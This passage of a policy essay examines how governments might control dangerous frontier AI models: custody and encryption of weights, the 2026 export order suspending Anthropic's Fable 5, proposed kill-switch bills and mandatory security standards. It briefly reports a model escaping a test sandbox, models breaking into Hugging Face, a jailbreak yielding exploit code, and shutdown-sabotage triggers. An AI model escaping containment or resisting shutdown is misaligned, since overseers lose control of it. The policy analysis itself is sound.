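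The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) noted that the fuel bank has no licence for highly enriched uranium, so Kazakhstan would have needed a separate legal framework and new facilities for the plan. The plant around the bank does have some relevant experience. In a project that began in 2001, it received 2,900 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 26 percent and diluted it under IAEA supervision, at a cost of about $2 million.

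Trust was the bigger obstacle. Rozanskij (2026) argued in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium* that only Russia and China could guarantee that Iran would get its uranium back if an agreement failed. Iran had reason to worry, because it sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in return for natural uranium under the 2015 nuclear deal, and three years later President Trump withdrew from the deal.

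Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium stockpile has come to nothing so far. Trump announced on 14 June that he had a final agreement with Iran, and two days later Khodjayev (2026) treated the offer as still open in *Will US take up Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium stockpile?* By November there was no settlement. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi also ruled out sending the stockpile abroad, although he thought the two sides could find another formula (JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*). Trump said on 1 December that the United States was no longer seeking a deal in any form, according to the Greek news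 site Enikos (2026).

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes an IAEA report of 13 November in which Grossi wrote that inspectors had lost track of Iran's uranium stock more than a year earlier. A custodian can only take what the owner hands over, and without an up-to-date inventory it can't tell whether the owner has kept some. A custodian of weights would have this problem from the start, because no inventory can prove that a company or state has handed over every copy.

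Returning the weights would be easier to guarantee than returning the uranium. The weights could be encrypted, with the developer, the government and the custodian each holding one share of a key that any two of them could rebuild. If the government broke the agreement, the developer and the custodian could unlock the weights without it. They could keep encrypted copies in several countries so that no single host country could withhold the weights, and a host that copied the file couldn't read it without two of the shares. This arrangement would suit a model that everyone had agreed to stop using. A custodian that also had to run the model would need decrypted weights, chips and engineers, and the host government could send spies to work there.

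## Could controlling access do the same job without custody?

A government can leave a dangerous model's weights with the developer and influence who may use the model. Because the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse an account, block certain questions or switch the service off, and officials can ask or order it to do so. These controls limit misuse through the interface, such as a customer getting help with a cyberattack, and make distillation harder. They don't stop a spy or an employee from copying the weights. In the invented example of the developer and the vault, restricting customer access would leave the yearly chance of theft at 10 percent.

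### Mythos Preview and its selected users

Developers can restrict access without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. According to *When Models are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the company said the model had found vulnerabilities in every operating system and browser. In one test Anthropic asked it to try to escape from a secure environment, and it did so and emailed one of its developers to tell him. Anthropic gave access to about 20 organisations at first, and later to about 150, through the Glasswing programme.

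*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports no theft of weights by the unauthorised group that gained access on the first day. Users receive the model's answers, not its weights, so the group would have needed a separate break-in to steal the weights. Anthropic could close the account the group used, but it couldn't have recalled a stolen copy.

### Ninety minutes' notice

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

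Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, while its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

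The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and didn't identify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the rules didn't require it.

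The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including one of its smallest, and reported that all could produce the same exploit.

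That test is more persuasive than most claims a company makes in its own defence, because outsiders can repeat it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, so officials may have known something the executives didn't. But if the Amazon report was the main evidence, the order was disproportionate.

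### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who queries Fable 5 never receives its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is a considerable stretch to call a chatbot's reply a release of the model.

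The department could answer that foreign companies distil models from their replies, so access amounts to a slow release. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export. In January the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use.

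Export law fits the weights much better, as Rozenshtein points out, because they are the technology itself. A licence requirement for the weights could stop a developer from selling them abroad. But the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so the requirement wouldn't affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the safeguards. Excluding them would leave fewer insiders able to steal the weights, although nationality is a crude guide to who is likely to do so. The Biden administration added some weights to the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

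### How the models came back

Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but others objected while it negotiated. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and the standard he had applied. They also asked whether models still on sale, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access.

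Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and to let its foreign employees use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the US government had worried about a Glasswing partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

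In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming questions more often (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The company promised government testers earlier access to important models and a share of its computing power. None of its published commitments gives the government a copy of the weights.

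Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter doesn't define a breach or provide for a hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this unpredictability is bad for investors and doesn't improve security. European lawmakers concluded that Europe needed its own AI because Washington could switch off American AI. If other governments act on that conclusion, the order will have encouraged more countries to build frontier models.

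### A review that is voluntary on paper

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

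Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government some access by letting the National Institute of Standards and Technology test their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements left out other frontier companies and didn't require anyone to publish the results. The new scheme could have similar gaps, because a developer may decline to take part.

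Companies now take a risk if they decline to participate voluntarily. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they avoid the voluntary process. On the day Lutnick partly relented over Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI had delayed the full public launch at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration was now dictating who could use both companies' restricted models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

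The White House hasn't published the rules, so outsiders can't settle the argument by reading them. It shared an outline of the framework with a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems fair for the two companies whose releases officials have held back, since both know what might happen if they refuse a request.

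None of the published documents transfers weights to the government. The executive order never mentions weights, and a developer could satisfy it by giving testers an account. The order requires suitable cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for any access the government receives. These would protect a model in the government's possession, but they don't require the developer to protect its own copy better.

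A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include technical support and joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum offers help but sets no standard that developers must meet. The Financial Times reported that officials and leading developers were drafting voluntary cybersecurity standards. A developer that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release, according to Fortune (2026).

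The reviews may create a new target for spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems will accumulate sensitive details about models and information on cyber threats.

### Powers to block or shut down a model

Several members of Congress want to give the government clearer powers over models or ensure that companies can shut them down. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

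| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model | In committee since July |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Require advanced models to have an off switch, which the company would control | Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models | A draft in mid-September |
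| FRONTIER Act (House) | Require large developers to publish and follow safety and security plans | In committee since July; one sponsor is rewriting it |

The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Paul objected to the off-switch bill because it might cover ordinary software, such as a program that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

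The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed of the shutdown proposals. It covers models that would cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earn at least $500 million a year. Officials could issue an order if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths. They would have to match the response to the danger, perhaps by disabling one ability before ordering a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and preserve the weights. A thief could therefore still steal the weights after a shutdown.

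Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have applied to that break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and models that a company hasn't offered to others. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) because he expects companies to do the minimum that the law requires and stop competing on safety.

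Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the session ended in early January, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

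### Requiring developers to guard their weights

A mandatory security standard would address theft, which access control does not. The developer would keep its weights but have to protect them to a level set by law, such as SL3 on RAND's scale now and SL4 by a fixed date. Congress did something similar for nuclear fuel in 1964, when it let companies own enriched uranium under licence and inspection.

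The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, contains the beginnings of such a standard. Each large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The plan would have to cover cybersecurity that protects unpublished weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. As introduced, the bill doesn't set a security level. A Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements within 180 days, so the protection could be strong or weak.

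The bill also leaves out smaller companies. It applies only to large developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, taken in over $50 million in revenue within three years, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A start-up that had spent $20 million on a dangerous biology model would be exempt. A standard aimed at proliferation would need to cover such a model based on its capabilities, regardless of its cost.

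A standard's main advantage is that it applies to every large developer at once. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has the invented 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Buying one model exclusively and moving it to the vault, where the risk is 2 percent, lowers that chance only to 36 percent. A standard that halved the risk at all five companies would lower it to 23 percent. Even a standard that cut each company's risk from 10 to 8 percent would do slightly better than the purchase, at 34 percent. Custody has the advantage when one model is much more dangerous than the rest.

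A standard set at SL5 would begin to resemble custody in place, because companies would probably need government help to reach it.

### Speed, cost and coverage

The table compares access control and security standards with two forms of custody. It assumes that if the government buys a model exclusively, it keeps that model off the market.

| | Access control | Mandatory standards | Custody in place | Exclusive purchase |
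|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, under export law | A year or more | Probably months | Probably months |
| Main cost | Lost sales and lost use | Developers' security spending | Government guards and security staff | The price, and the public's loss of the model |
| Reversible? | Yes, within days | Yes, but not the spending | Yes | Only if the government keeps a copy |
| Misuse by customers | Limits it | No effect | No effect | Ends it |
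| Theft, including by insiders | Little effect | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it if no other copy survives |
| Sale of the weights | Export controls can block foreign sales | Only if the rules bind the buyer too | Only if the agreement forbids it | Prevents it |
| Publication by the developer | Only with a separate ban | No effect | Only if the agreement forbids it | Prevents it |
| Distillation | Limits it | No effect | No effect | Prevents more of it |
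| Independent development | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Access control is by far the fastest option. Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply, while Project Sapphire took ten months. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after enactment to publish their plans. That delay matters less for a standard than for a purchase, because a standard also protects the models that developers train later.

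Being able to reverse a decision is valuable when the evidence is as disputed as it was in June. The government lifted its order after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 a day later. If the government had instead bought exclusive ownership of the model on the same evidence, it would have paid billions of dollars, and Anthropic would have deleted its main product. The June order still harmed businesses such as Legion, which had no warning and received no compensation.

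Restricting access can help a little against theft, because a model with few users can run on a much slower outgoing connection, which makes its weights slower to copy out. But a public order restricting access could attract thieves, as could news of a purchase. If thieves had copied Fable 5 before 12 June, they would still have had the model after the shutdown ended everyone else's access.

Access control and security standards work best together. The government could restrict access to a new model immediately, while a permanent standard protected the weights. They would cover most of the risks that custody in place covers, as well as misuse by customers. The government also wouldn't have to run the security itself. They wouldn't stop a developer from selling the weights within the country or publishing them.

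### Models that anyone can download

Neither measure does much to control an open-weight model after its release. The export rules generally exempt software its developer has already distributed widely. Forrest warns that government action taken after an open model's release may fail. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that offer their models through their own service. If such a company also published the weights, a shutdown order would stop its service but not the copies running elsewhere.

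The government has more influence before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A regulator could use that assessment to argue for delay, but forbidding publication would raise the unsettled free-speech question. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that published its model from China.

This gap also weakens the case for restricting closed models. One of the eight models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which has published the weights of other Kimi models. An access order has some value for more advanced abilities because open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, but once an open-weight model catches up, the order mainly inconveniences customers who prefer the American product.
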